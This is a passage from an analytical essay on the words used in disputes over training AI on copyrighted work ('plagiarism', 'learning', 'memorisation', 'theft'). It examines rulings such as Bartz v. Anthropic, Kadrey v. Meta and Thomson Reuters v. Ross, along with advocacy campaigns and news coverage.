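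This finding came from three studies of American adults recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, according to a summary on the legal blog Written Description (2015). Such samples don't represent the country, but Fast, Olson and Mandel (2017), in *Intuitive intellectual property law*, repeated the test with a nationally representative sample, and the main findings held up. Mandel and colleagues think the mistake helps explain illegal copying online, since people who believe copyright is about credit may see no harm in sharing a song if they name the band.

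Darcy and colleagues also cite a 2013 survey in which 78% of Americans called violations of physical property rights a serious offence, but only 40% said the same of intellectual property violations. The survey predates the argument about AI, but the gap agrees with the research on file-sharing.

These findings suggest that "plagiarism" might turn people against AI companies more effectively than "infringement" would. If people care more about lost credit than about copying, a word that means taking credit should provoke more disapproval. This is an inference, because none of these experiments described the same act with two different words. Participants in Darcy's second study reacted to different acts, and most of the stories they read did not need the word "plagiarism" to make the character look bad.

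There are also reasons to doubt it. People in these studies condemned characters who falsely took credit, but a company that trains a model on a novel doesn't publish the novel under its own name. A listener who hears "plagiarism" may expect a false claim of authorship. Many will also think first of students, as Chomsky and Keegin did. People with a stake in the dispute often ask for something other than credit. Darcy and colleagues mention a British government consultation in which 88% of respondents to an online questionnaire wanted AI companies to license works in all cases, which would mean permission and payment. Those people chose to respond, so they don't represent the British public.

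The word "plagiarism" also has a practical drawback for authors. If the novelist convinces everyone that training is plagiarism, the obvious remedy is attribution. The company could then publish a list of the ten million works in its data set, including hers, and largely answer the charge without paying her. Credit in individual outputs would mean more to her, but according to Plagiarism Today, the company often couldn't tell which sources lay behind an answer, or the list would be very long and each source's contribution trivial.

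American copyright law would give her little help in getting even that. It protects mainly economic rights and recognises an author's claim to credit only in scattered cases. French law gives authors "moral rights" that they can't sign away, including the right to have their name on their work. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, includes a version of these rights. Owners can also require credit through Creative Commons licences, which permit copying in advance. The basic one lets anyone use a work, even commercially, as long as they credit its creator. A photographer who chose that licence has a real complaint about attribution if a company ignores it.

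Lemley and Ouellette (2025), in *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI*, advise against changing the law to punish plagiarism directly. They treat infringement, plagiarism and careless scholarship as separate harms that call for separate responses, and they warn that copyright was never meant to punish every case of free-riding. Frye, replying in *Aspirational Attribution* (2026), agrees about the law but doubts that academic rules on plagiarism deserve much respect. Lemley and Ouellette say that credit gives scholars a reason to write, and Frye answers that they offer no evidence for this.

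### Who is the plagiarist?

On one view, only people plagiarise. A model does not claim to have written anything and has no reputation to build, and a student who asks it for an essay knows where the essay came from. If she hands it in as her own, she is the plagiarist. Martin calls this a reasonable position, since language models have no purposes and do not understand what they are doing.

Martin still thinks it useful to call models plagiarists because, like human plagiarists, they paraphrase without naming sources, repeat other people's ideas, and copy references from other papers. He compares a model to a speechwriter who copies passages from someone else's speech into one that a politician then takes credit for. But we blame the speechwriter because he knows what he is doing, and Martin has already conceded that a model doesn't.

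A company can also take credit through its product, as in the Bard case, where the answer implied that Google had run tests that Tom's Hardware had run. There was one identifiable source, so a link would have fixed the problem, but few outputs are like this. *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, a January 2024 article by the artist Reid Southen and a co-author, describes how short prompts made Midjourney produce near-copies of famous film shots and recognisable pictures of the Simpsons. The article calls such images plagiaristic, but anyone who recognises the Simpsons knows that Midjourney didn't invent them. "Infringing" would describe the problem better, as the article also says.

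The charge of plagiarism fits an AI company best when it concerns who is admired for the writing. People are impressed by how well a model writes, and they tend to credit the engineers who built it and give very little credit to the novelists whose sentences shaped its parameters. Darcy and colleagues similarly suggest that unclear origins make it hard to allocate payment or credit fairly. But they offer this as an interpretation of the backlash against AI, and their experiments did not include a company that trains a model.

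## "Learning": the comparison with human readers

Companies accused of theft or plagiarism usually answer that their models learned from the books, as writers do. A man who wants to write fiction can borrow our novelist's book from a library, notice how she builds a scene, and later publish a novel himself. He owes her nothing, even if her influence is obvious. By this argument, a company whose model learns from the book in the same way should owe her nothing either.

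*Metaphors we judge (AI) by* (Smit, 2026) quotes a July 2025 speech in which President Donald Trump made the popular version of this comparison. Trump said that nobody could expect an AI company to pay for every article its system reads, because people may read an article and learn from it. He distinguished this from copying or plagiarising the article.

Copyright law partly supports the comparison between AI training and human reading, because it does not reserve reading to the copyright owner. But a person can read a library book without copying it, whereas a company cannot train a model without copying. The company, unlike the reader, therefore needs fair use. The comparison helps the company only if learning also excuses the copying.

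### "Fair learning"

The best-known scholarly version of this comparison is *Fair Learning*, which Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey published in the Texas Law Review in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. (Lemley later co-wrote the article on plagiarism and copyright discussed in the previous section.) Copyright leaves facts and ideas free for anyone to use, and Lemley and Casey argue that someone who copies a work only to get at them should usually have a fair use defence. For example, a carmaker that copies a million photographs to train software to recognise stop signs is using them for what the signs look like, not for any photographer's choice of light.

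They also argue that a training set may contain works by too many owners for any company to negotiate with them all, so a rule requiring permission would in practice stop the training without getting anyone paid.

*Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* (2025), a Northern District of California case that thirteen authors brought over Meta's Llama models, offers some evidence for this. Meta's head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. The company then found that the right to license books for AI training generally belonged to individual authors, not publishers, and that no organisation licensed it on their behalf. Judge Vince Chhabria was not persuaded by the wider claim that paying would stop the technology. He wrote that if the books are as necessary as the companies say, the companies will find a way to pay for them. The Anthropic settlement has since shown that one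 company can pay a very large number of owners, at least once and under a court's supervision.

Lemley and Casey conceded that their argument is harder to make when a system needs the expression itself. A language model trained on novels seems to be such a system. In *Bartz v Anthropic PBC*, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, Judge William Alsup held that the fair use factor on the nature of the work favoured the authors because Anthropic had chosen their books "for their expressive qualities". Meta's engineers similarly wanted books because they are long, well written and consistent in style.

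A defender of training can reply that anyone may use grammar, pacing and style, however well a novelist handles them, and that software can find them only through her sentences. The reply is serious, but a defender who makes it can no longer claim that the company, like the carmaker, has no interest in how the author expressed herself.

### What human learners pay for, and what they may copy

David Atkinson's *Unfair Learning* (2025) accepts the comparison with people but argues that it weakens the companies' case. Atkinson says every argument for letting AI companies copy freely applies at least as well to human beings. People also learn from books and write new ones, and the public benefits. Yet the law expects a student to buy the textbook or find a library that has bought it. If learning excused copying, hardly anyone would need to pay for books.

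The objection that human readers get their books legally is strong against a company that downloaded books from a pirate site. It is much weaker against a company that bought a copy, as a human reader might, and the novelist would then receive one royalty at most. Authors who want a licence fee for training therefore need to show that training differs from reading.

Robert Brauneis, a law professor at George Washington University, disputes the premise that people may learn freely. In a 2025 article in the Columbia Journal of Law & the Arts, he compared the training of human authors with the training of models and argued that human learners have no general immunity from copyright. A music student who photocopies a whole book of scores may be infringing, even if she does it to learn. The Copyright Office adopted this reasoning in its 2025 report on training. It noted that a student could not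 copy every book in a library for her own education and call that fair use, and it saw no reason to give a computer more latitude.

Defenders of training can reasonably reply that a student who copies scores does so to avoid buying them, while a company that scans a book it has bought does so because software can't read paper. Judge Alsup saw Anthropic's scanning in roughly this way. But "the model learned" describes only the purpose of the copying, and fair use also depends on how the copying affects the author's market.

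The effect on the market depends partly on scale. A village might let anyone pick blackberries from its hedges because a person can carry home only a few pounds, and it could consistently object when a company arrives with a harvester. Brauneis thinks copyright lawmakers could similarly leave reading and remembering unrestricted because human readers are slow and forgetful. The Copyright Office agreed, reasoning that a person keeps an imperfect impression of a book, shaped by her history and personality, while training involves exact copies and leads to a system that can write at a speed no person can match.

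Rights holders and their critics disagree about whether AI training has hurt anyone yet. The Copyright Alliance called a comparison with schoolchildren "absurd", citing generative AI's speed, scale and ability to memorise. Authors Alliance, an authors' group that favours wide access to knowledge, countered in *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) that AI has so far tended to help human efforts to research and create, and has seldom replaced them. Their disagreement is about the market for books, so thinking about how people learn cannot settle it.

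### Two judges, two days apart

Both sides have used the comparison in court. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors' lawyers argued, in Alsup's summary, that using books to train Claude was like using them to teach any person to read and write, so authors should be able to forbid it.

Alsup also likened AI training to human reading but drew the opposite conclusion. In his June 23, 2025 order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he wrote that everyone reads texts and then writes new ones. People may have to pay to get a book in the first place, he wrote, but making them pay each time they read it, remembered it or drew on it in their own writing would be "unthinkable".

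Judge Alsup relied on the comparison for two of the four fair use factors. On the purpose of the use, he held that training was highly transformative because the models had read the books "like any reader aspiring to be a writer", to create something different. On the effect on the market, the authors had argued that Claude would produce large numbers of competing books, even if none of them copied theirs. Alsup answered that they might as well complain that "training schoolchildren to write well" would lead to an explosion of competing works. Copyright, he said, does not protect authors from that kind of competition. Techdirt's blog post *Judge Alsup* welcomed the ruling on training and described it as treating training as equivalent to how people learn from earlier works.

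Chhabria, a judge in the same district, answered him two days later. He said teaching children to write is "not remotely like" making a product that one person can use to generate countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. He called the comparison an "inapt analogy" and said it was no reason to dismiss the most important of the four fair use factors.

Chhabria also rejected a version of the comparison that favoured the authors. Some law professors had told the court that people are always learning from books, and that wanting to learn has never been enough to make copying fair. They argued that if training is the same as human learning, it has no new purpose and is not transformative. According to Smit, Chhabria gave two reasons for disagreeing. A model takes in statistical patterns by making predictions billions or trillions of times, which is not how a person reads. Meta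 was also building a tool that anyone could use to write almost anything, which is different from teaching one pupil.

Once he had set the comparison aside, Chhabria could take market dilution seriously. He expected it to vary by type of book. Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate*, a celebrated biography of Lyndon Johnson, would probably keep its readers, but a model that can produce endless biographies would hurt lesser-known books about Johnson. Romance and spy novels also looked vulnerable. Memoirs were harder to judge, because people read them out of interest in the author. Chhabria thought that training on copyrighted works without permission would probably be illegal in most cases.

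Meta nevertheless won. The authors had concentrated on two other kinds of harm. They argued that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books, but the snippets were too small to matter. They also argued that Meta had cost them licence fees for training, but Chhabria held that they were not entitled to that market. (Judges worry that counting such fees would be circular, since any copier who relies on fair use has not paid one.) The authors hardly mentioned dilution and offered no evidence that Llama's output would dilute the market for their own books. Chhabria therefore granted Meta summary judgment on training, deciding the question without a trial. He wrote that the ruling showed only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments" and had not gathered the evidence for the right one.

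The dilution passage did not decide the case. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025) describes it as dicta, meaning remarks that were not needed to reach the result. Other judges may find dicta persuasive but do not have to follow them. The U.S. Copyright Office's index entry, *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*, records that Chhabria considered this indirect harm "highly relevant" and lists the outcome as fair use.

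### What "memorisation" means in court

Computer scientists took many of their words for neural networks, including "memorisation", from the study of the mind. Researchers do not dispute that models memorise in the narrow technical sense of storing a text closely enough to reproduce it. Smit cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data, and notes that one Llama model has memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter book.

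Outside computer science, people associate "memorising" with a child learning a poem at school, which they don't normally think of as copyright infringement. The legal scholar Andrés Guadamuz draws on this when he argues that "memorisation is not an exclusive right of the author", since otherwise learning a poem by heart could get someone sued. OpenAI made a similar comparison in comments to the Copyright Office, saying its models are "much like a person who has read a book and sets it down" because they can't consult the training material afterwards. Google told the Office that a model contains no copy of its training data, only numerical weights.

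In everyday use, "memorised" makes a model sound innocent, but its technical sense comes close to describing a copy. American law defines a copy as a material object in which someone has fixed a work so that people can perceive or reproduce it, with the help of a machine if necessary. If a short prompt reliably brings back a chapter of a novel, then the text is somewhere in the model's parameters in a form that a machine can recover. Because of the word's everyday sense, a company's lawyer can admit that the model "memorised" the chapter and sound as though he has admitted very little.

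In November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich ruled on a lawsuit against OpenAI by GEMA, which collects royalties for Germany's songwriters and music publishers. GEMA had sued because ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of well-known German songs. OpenAI argued, much as it had to the Copyright Office, that its models only reflected statistical relationships. The court held that the memorised lyrics were copies inside the model. It accepted that training can fall under the European exception for text and data mining, but not if it leaves permanent copies in the finished model.

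To benefit from the Munich ruling, the novelist would have to show that the model can reproduce her own text, and models have memorised little of most books. If the model has not memorised hers, the ruling leaves the company free to train on her novel as long as it obtained the book lawfully and her publisher had not opted out. The Copyright Office similarly said in its report that whether a model's weights infringe depends on how much protected expression they have retained.

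The Munich court did not really disagree with the English court that decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI* the same month, according to Wolters Kluwer's *How Metaphors Can Make or Break AI Copyright Cases*, a short version of Smit's article. Commentators often contrast the two rulings, but Getty, a photo agency, in the end did not argue that the model contained a copy of any particular picture. It argued that making the weights would have been an infringement if done in Britain.

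Smit, a lawyer and historian at Leiden University, thinks courts should call a model's memorisation "copying". Human memory is unreliable and changes each time we recall something, whereas a model's parameters stay fixed until somebody retrains it. A company can also distribute a model worldwide, and people have downloaded Llama models more than a billion times.

The point about distribution seems the better one. An actor may memorize a living playwright's work and recite it perfectly on request, and the law still doesn't treat his memory as an infringing copy. He needs permission only when he performs the play in public or writes it down. His memory may be as exact as a file, but nobody can copy it and sell the copies.

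### Did the comparison decide the cases?

Smit argues more broadly that the metaphors lawyers use to picture AI come before their legal analysis and can affect its outcome without their noticing. Smit draws on *Metaphors We Live By*, a 1980 book in which George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argued that people think in metaphors as well as speak in them. A good metaphor usually explains something obscure by comparing it to something familiar. Comparing a neural network to a brain does not do this, because most lawyers understand neither. Smit suspects that this makes it easier to take the comparison literally.

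On Smit's reading, Alsup reasoned that learning is free and training is learning, so training is free. He then argued in reverse that charging for a model's training would mean charging schoolchildren for reading. Smit calls this a "reverse reductio" because it makes a claim about machines look absurd by applying it to people.

Smit rejects the middle step, that training is learning, as only a metaphor. This objection depends on a view of the mind that Smit admits others don't share, since some people think brains and computers learn in essentially the same way. Alsup also didn't need the step to be literally true. Training only had to resemble reading in the ways that matter to copyright. Smit allows for this in a footnote, but says Alsup should then have explained it more clearly. This criticism is better than the objection to the metaphor, because Alsup never says which similarities count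 or why a difference in scale doesn't.

It's harder to show that the metaphor caused the ruling, because we can't tell from a judge's written justification how he reached his decision. Alsup may already have believed that copying to build something new is fair, and then used schoolchildren as a vivid example. But we can remove the comparison and check whether his reasoning still holds.

Alsup's conclusion about the purpose of the use does not depend on the comparison with human learning. Chhabria thought that training was nothing like human learning, but he also found it transformative, writing, "There's no disputing that". On the amount copied, according to the Copyright Office's summary, Alsup relied on the need for large quantities of high-quality text, which has little to do with the comparison with schoolchildren.

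The comparison matters much more to Alsup's reasoning on market harm. Without the schoolchildren, his answer to the authors' argument about competing books is only that copyright does not protect them from this kind of competition, which is exactly what they disputed. The comparison largely took the place of a reason, but it may not have changed the result. Chhabria took the same worry about competition seriously, and Meta still won because the authors had no evidence. Anthropic might have won in front of him too.

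Smit's contrast between the two judges is a little too neat. The blog version says that Chhabria came to "the opposite conclusion", which is right about his general view of training but not about who won. The article adds that he does not reason from human beings to AI or back again. He did reject the comparison when the lawyers made it, but his own account of the technology says that language models "learn to understand language". His opinion also uses metaphors, saying that companies "feed" books into models, which could "flood" the market. "Flood" may make the models' output sound like a disaster, just as "learning" may make training sound harmless.

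In a more recent case, the judges used the word "learn" but ruled against the company. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for it, using thousands of headnotes, the short summaries that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its legal research service, Westlaw. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, says the program "had to learn" what made an opinion relevant to a question. A footnote describes machine learning as software that improves at a task by analysing examples, "effectively learning to recognize patterns".

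None of this helped Ross, which had advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices. Some law firms had switched. The court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and held that the use was not fair. In a passage quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the judges treat training as an intermediate step towards a competing service, which made the use "minimally transformative at best". At the hearing in June, according to Law360's *4 Key Takeaways From 3rd Circ. Arguments Over AI Training*, they had asked similarly traditional questions about what Ross had copied, why, and whether its product competed with the original.

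In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the trial judge revised his own 2023 opinion and ruled against Ross on fair use, remarking that "a wise man knows when he is wrong" (Bibas, 2025). He was judging the same program both times, so describing it as a machine that learns can hardly explain why he changed his mind.

*Ross* is only one case, and an easier one for the copyright owner than a suit over a chatbot, because Ross wanted to replace the service it had copied from and its program generated no new text. The Third Circuit stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, though copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in such cases soon.

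In these rulings, the comparison with human readers mattered little where there was direct evidence about the market or the model, such as the law firms that left Westlaw or the lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. It mattered most in *Bartz*, on whether copyright owners can object to competition from works that copy nothing of theirs. The law had not settled that question, and Alsup answered it by comparing AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write.

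## How the vocabularies spread through artists, companies and the press

By the end of 2022, people arguing about AI training already had most of the words they still use. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, two programs that make pictures from written instructions, had opened to the public that summer. Illustrators soon noticed people typing their names into these programs to get pictures in their style. Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes, found that users had done this with his name tens of thousands of times. He told *MIT Technology Review* in September that he feared he would no longer be able to find his own work online among the imitations. He was complaining about competition and visibility, which a licence fee would not have solved.

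Harsher words came with organised protest. In November 2022, programmers sued Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and OpenAI over Copilot, a tool that writes code, accusing them of "software piracy on an unprecedented scale". In December, artists on the portfolio site ArtStation posted the same anti-AI image until it filled the front page. Alexander Nanitchkov, an illustrator who helped start the protest, described artists' work as "soullessly stolen".

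That same month David Holz, the founder of Midjourney, gave the Associated Press what became the standard reply. He asked whether a person may look at somebody else's picture, learn from it and make a similar one. He said that people obviously may, and that to the extent AIs learn as people do, it is much the same thing. When President Trump gave the popular version of this argument in July 2025, he left out Holz's qualifier "to the extent".

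In January 2023 the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued the makers of three image generators, and their lawyers called Stable Diffusion "a 21st-century collage tool". The phrase caught on for a while, but it was a claim about how the program works, and engineers could answer that a trained model doesn't store pictures and paste pieces of them together. The word "theft" lasted longer, perhaps partly because it is a claim about what the developers owed the artists, which explaining the engineering can't refute.

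The wording of the open letters of 2023 depended heavily on whom they addressed. The May letter about the greatest art heist in history asked publishers not to use AI illustration. In July, thousands of authors signed an Authors Guild letter to the heads of AI companies, seeking payment. It used a gentler image, comparing books to "endless meals for which there has been no bill". Two months later the Guild and a group of novelists sued OpenAI, and their complaint alleged "systematic theft on a mass scale".

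But the language did not get steadily harsher. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, its spokesman, quoted by Fortune (2023), said only that the law required the companies to get the paper's permission first. The complaint, in a passage quoted by Brookings, accused them of trying to "free-ride" on the paper's investment. In October 2024 the composer Ed Newton-Rex, who had resigned from Stability AI over the issue, published a one-sentence statement calling the "unlicensed use" of creative works for training an unjust threat to people's livelihoods. Tens of thousands of people signed it, so a large coalition evidently could form around a statement that did not mention theft.

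### Complaints written for two audiences

In the American suits of 2025 and 2026, lawyers often used "theft" in their account of events and "infringement" in the legal claims. On August 28, 2026, Sony, Warner and other music publishers sued Anthropic, accusing it, its chief executive and a co-founder of one of the "most blatant ongoing thefts of intellectual property in history". According to Piracy Monitor's *Music publishers sue Anthropic for ‘brazen campaign of illegally torrenting’*, all four counts in the suit were for infringement. Reporters are more likely to quote the accusation of theft than the counts a judge will rule on.

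They have a practical reason to do so. American libel law generally protects a fair and accurate report of a court filing, so a newspaper takes much less legal risk by quoting "theft" from a complaint than by making the accusation itself. Fortune added "alleged" in its headline on the same suit, *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft* (Hong, 2026). When the journalist John Carreyrou and other writers sued six AI companies in December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025) quoted their phrase "deliberate act of theft" in its second paragraph. One of the companies, xAI, responded with "Legacy Media Lies".

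Sometimes a reporter supplies the label. Windows Central, a technology news site, quoted publishers who accused OpenAI and Microsoft of having "secretly crawled" their sites and copied articles "without authorization". The site then paraphrased them as saying that the companies had made billions from "stealing their work". That may reflect how the publishers feel, but the quoted passage doesn't use the word "stealing". Lawyers also choose labels for their press releases. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm representing the authors who sued Anthropic, called *Bartz* a "literary piracy" lawsuit in its settlement announcement, *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025). That fits the claims they settled, but the original lawsuit was also about training.

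### "Learning", "reading" and "publicly available"

AI companies made their case mostly in official comments and blog posts. In comments to the US Copyright Office in late 2023, Google wrote that training would raise no copyright questions if it could be done without making copies, because it would then be like reading a book and learning the facts and ideas in it. Google used the comparison carefully, acknowledging that copying is the difficulty. In January 2024, OpenAI replied to *The New York Times* in a blog post that compared its training data to the broad education that prepares people to solve new problems.

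In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House proposals for national AI policy, including what it called a copyright strategy to promote "the freedom to learn". The strategy would protect American models' ability to learn from copyrighted material, which OpenAI presented as a way to stay ahead of China. The phrase applied a word usually used of people to a commercial product, when the freedom at issue was the owner's freedom to copy.

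By 2026 the companies were relying on several terms at once. OpenAI and Microsoft defended training in court partly by comparing it to a student reading books, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft exec says AI training might be the "largest labor theft* (2026). OpenAI's page of responses to the newspaper, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, refers to "the longstanding principle of fair use". OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Bloomberg that the company's models "empower innovation" and "are trained on publicly available data".

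A novel in a public library is available to anyone and still under copyright, so "publicly available" doesn't mean "free to use", though the two phrases sound close. A company can use "publicly available" to rebut the accusation that it broke into something, but not the accusation that it copied something without permission. In the publishers' suit that Pusateri was answering, even the first rebuttal was in dispute, because the publishers said that some of the articles had been behind paywalls.

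The companies also had a legal argument that does not depend on comparing AI with people. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that in the companies' September 2026 motions, OpenAI said that copyright does not protect reported facts and cited studies suggesting that ChatGPT's answers do not replace the newspaper's articles. The *Times* could likewise make its main charge, that the companies were building commercial substitutes, without mentioning theft.

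### "Stealing Isn't Innovation"

Record companies, performers' unions and other groups formed the Human Artistry Campaign in March 2023. On January 22, 2026, the coalition launched its "Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign. Nearly 800 creators had signed by then, according to *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech's Alleged AI Copyright Theft*, an article on the intellectual property news site IPWatchdog. They included the singers Bonnie Raitt and Chaka Khan, members of R.E.M., and Andrea Bartz, the novelist who had led the case against Anthropic. The Authors Guild thanked members including George Saunders, Jodi Picoult and Jonathan Franzen for signing.

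The organisers bought full-page newspaper advertisements and put the slogan in bus stations. They also asked the signatories to post the same graphics on the same day, so that anyone who followed several of them would see what the Guild called "a visual traffic jam of static". This method gets a phrase to a very large number of people at once without relying on press coverage. But because the people repeating the phrase already agreed with it, how often it was repeated is a poor measure of how many people it persuaded.

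The campaign's texts accused technology companies of "illegal mass harvesting", a "massive rip-off" and trying to "get away with theft". Moiya McTier, an adviser to the campaign, was more measured in her own statement, saying that companies were using creative work "without authorization".

The campaign's demands were also milder than its slogan. It wanted AI companies to license the works they train on, stronger enforcement, and a right for creators to opt out of training. Asking for licences implies that the use is acceptable at a price. If the law gave creators only an opt-out right, training would be lawful until an owner objected, as it is under Article 4 of the EU directive, whereas theft is illegal even if the owner has not objected beforehand. A supporter could answer that taking a rental car without paying is still theft, even though the owner rents it out. On that reading, "stealing"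 describes only training without a licence.

"Illegal" was harder to defend. The fair use rulings for Anthropic and Meta were seven months old by then, and no appeals court had overturned them. The campaign's best evidence was that several AI companies had signed licensing deals, which it said proved that they "know the law and recognize the market". But a company may pay to avoid a lawsuit, or to get cleaner files than a web crawler can collect, without believing that it has to. An anonymous commenter on the IPWatchdog article used the same deals to argue that unlicensed training has not destroyed the licensing market, since owners are selling licences while other companies train without them. That is a fair answer to anyone who says the market is already gone, but it does not show that prices would be as low if everybody had to pay.

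In late February two Washington policy groups published an essay calling for "Precision Not Panic". The Foundation for American Innovation leans right and favours new technology, and Public Knowledge is a consumer group that has long opposed broad copyright claims. They accused the campaign of "reductionist rhetoric" and of passing off simple slogans as policy. Their most substantial objection was that if training needs licences, the companies and rights holders big enough to negotiate will make deals with each other, and independent artists are unlikely to benefit. They also spent much of the essay attacking the NO FAKES Act, a bill about unauthorised digital replicas of people's voices and faces.

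The Copyright Alliance, which had joined the campaign, defended it in IPWatchdog's *A Response to Opposition of the ‘Stealing Isn’t Innovation’ Campaign*. By then the campaign had more than 1,000 signatories, including organisations. The Alliance mocked the critics for writing 1,300 words against a three-word slogan and pointed out, correctly, that the advertisements were about training, not digital replicas. It also called the two groups "proxies" for "Big AI", a label that helps readers dismiss an argument without considering it. To show that technology's defenders exaggerate too, it cited the investor Marc Andreessen's remark that slowing AI would be "a form of murder".

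The reply answered the critics well on licensing. Independent artists may get little from a licensing system, but if training needs no licence, they have nothing to sell and no say. The reply added that large-scale licensing of independent work already exists in practical forms. The critics could still say that having something to sell is worth little to an artist whose work is one part in a billion of a data set. Such an artist's earnings would depend on prices that nobody has yet agreed.

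According to the reply, people had "widely, and correctly" understood the slogan to mean that willing buyers and sellers should license training. Most people who see "stealing" on a bus station wall would probably not infer that on their own. Campaigners often use a short phrase for the public and a more exact one for policy readers, and here the exact one is much easier to defend.

### "The largest theft of labor in human history"

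On September 17, 2026, the federal court in Manhattan unsealed a 92-page brief in which the news publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft had asked Judge Stein to rule for them without a trial. The brief opens with two quotations from Brent Hecht, Microsoft's Director of Applied Science. *'The largest theft of labor in human history'* (Constantin, 2026) gives the fullest account of what he wrote. In one document he predicted that the public would regard the way AI models absorb its work as "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". In another he wrote that this was perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history".

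Hecht was predicting other people's opinion in the sentence about "astonishing theft", and he qualified the sentence about labour with "perhaps". He also wrote "labor", not "property". Hecht is a research scientist who has taught computer science at Northwestern University. Before ChatGPT, he and his colleagues published papers arguing that the public does unpaid work for technology companies by producing the data they depend on. On that view, the theft most resembles unpaid wages, so his phrase is similar to Goetze's argument that developers of image generators take artists' labour.

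Some of the news coverage dropped Hecht's qualifications. Law360's *'Astonishing Theft'* reported that he had called the scraping "potentially" the largest theft of labour, and TechSpot's headline said that it "might be". The headline of Dent (2026), *Microsoft executive called OpenAI's web scraping the 'largest theft of labor'*, has no such qualifier. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Microsoft Director Privately Admitted AI Was the "Largest Theft of Labor*, presented the phrase as a confession, and the article described Hecht's prediction about public opinion as something "top AI executives have admitted". By October, The Freelance's *The ‘largest theft of labor in human history’* (2026), in a newsletter for members of a British journalists' union, stated "for the record" that the scraping *is* the largest theft. In these few articles, which are not a representative sample, the claim mostly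 became firmer as it moved away from the document.

Some of the outlets had a stake in the dispute. *The New York Times*, which covered the unsealing, was a plaintiff, and so was Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, PCMag and Mashable. Constantin noted that the companies suing were direct peers of her own publication. The word "theft" probably comes fairly easily to journalists reporting on whether somebody took journalists' work, even when they try to be fair.

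Listeners can discount the word "theft" from a novelist because she wants to be paid. Hecht had no such motive, and his employer, Microsoft, had an interest in the opposite view. The Freelance made this point when it told its readers that the phrase was "not polemic from a disaffected author in London". Hecht's phrase also contradicted Microsoft's public vocabulary. In June 2024 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of the company's AI division, had said that people had treated material on the open web as "freeware" since the 1990s.

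An insider's word deserves extra weight, though, only when the insider knows something that outsiders don't. In May 2026 five publishers and the novelist Scott Turow sued Meta, and according to Gadget Review's *Zuckerberg Allegedly Personally Ordered the Scraping of Copyrighted Material To Train AI*, they quoted Meta's own documents on "a dataset we know to be pirated". Meta's staff were in a good position to know where their files came from, so the quotation is strong evidence that the dataset was pirated. But whether training is theft is a moral and legal question, and a computer scientist at Microsoft has no special knowledge of the answer. *Copyright Infringement Still Isn’t Theft* (Downes, 2026) quotes a blunter version of this objection from Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, who said that an executive's statement "doesn't change the underlying facts". Downes, a Canadian writer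 on education, agreed and called it well established that training on lawfully acquired text is legal. He was relying on Judge Alsup's ruling, which other judges don't have to follow.

Hecht's remarks may still matter in court. American rules of evidence generally let a party use an employee's statements about their work against their employer. Hecht also wrote that a win for the defendants would arguably "make a complete mockery of the idea of 'fair use'", and the publishers' lawyers say that such admissions "eviscerate" the defence. Judge Stein will decide for himself what fair use means. If he finds infringement, a warning from inside the company could help to show that the infringement was wilful, which raises the maximum statutory damages from $30,000 to $150,000 per work.

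The less vivid quotations may help the publishers more. *Microsoft Exec Warned AI Web Scraping Makes A Mockery Of Fair Use* (Harper, 2026) reports that Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, wrote in 2023 that "users won't click" however prominently OpenAI showed links to its sources, and that its products were "largely substitutive, period". "Substitutive" almost exactly fits the fourth fair use factor, which concerns the effect of a use on the market for the original work. Wilkins attributes some of the same words to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, but TechSpot, like Harper, points to an executive who worked on ChatGPT. Constantin adds that Microsoft's data showed its Copilot assistant cutting clicks through to news sites by up to 94%.

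The book authors in the combined litigation, who had their own documents in the release, chose the word "piracy". In the headline of *Unsealed Briefs in Authors' Case v. Microsoft/OpenAI* (2026), the Authors Guild says that executives knew their "mass book piracy" was illegal. Each group's preferred word suits its own facts quite well, since the news publishers accuse the companies mainly of crawling websites, while the authors also accuse them of using pirated books.

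### What researchers have counted in the news

Examples like these show that a word was in use, but not how common it was. Researchers measure that with content analysis, which means sorting every item in a defined set of articles or posts by the same rules. Many such studies cover AI in the news, but none seems to have measured how often coverage of AI and copyright uses "theft", "piracy" or "learning", or whether the word comes from the reporter or a quoted source. The closest studies measure whose concerns the coverage reflects.

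Before generative AI, press coverage of AI largely reflected companies' concerns. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined 760 articles from six British news outlets and found that nearly 60% were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, about twice as many as from universities. Journalists who depended on companies for stories would probably use the companies' terms as well, though the study did not test that.

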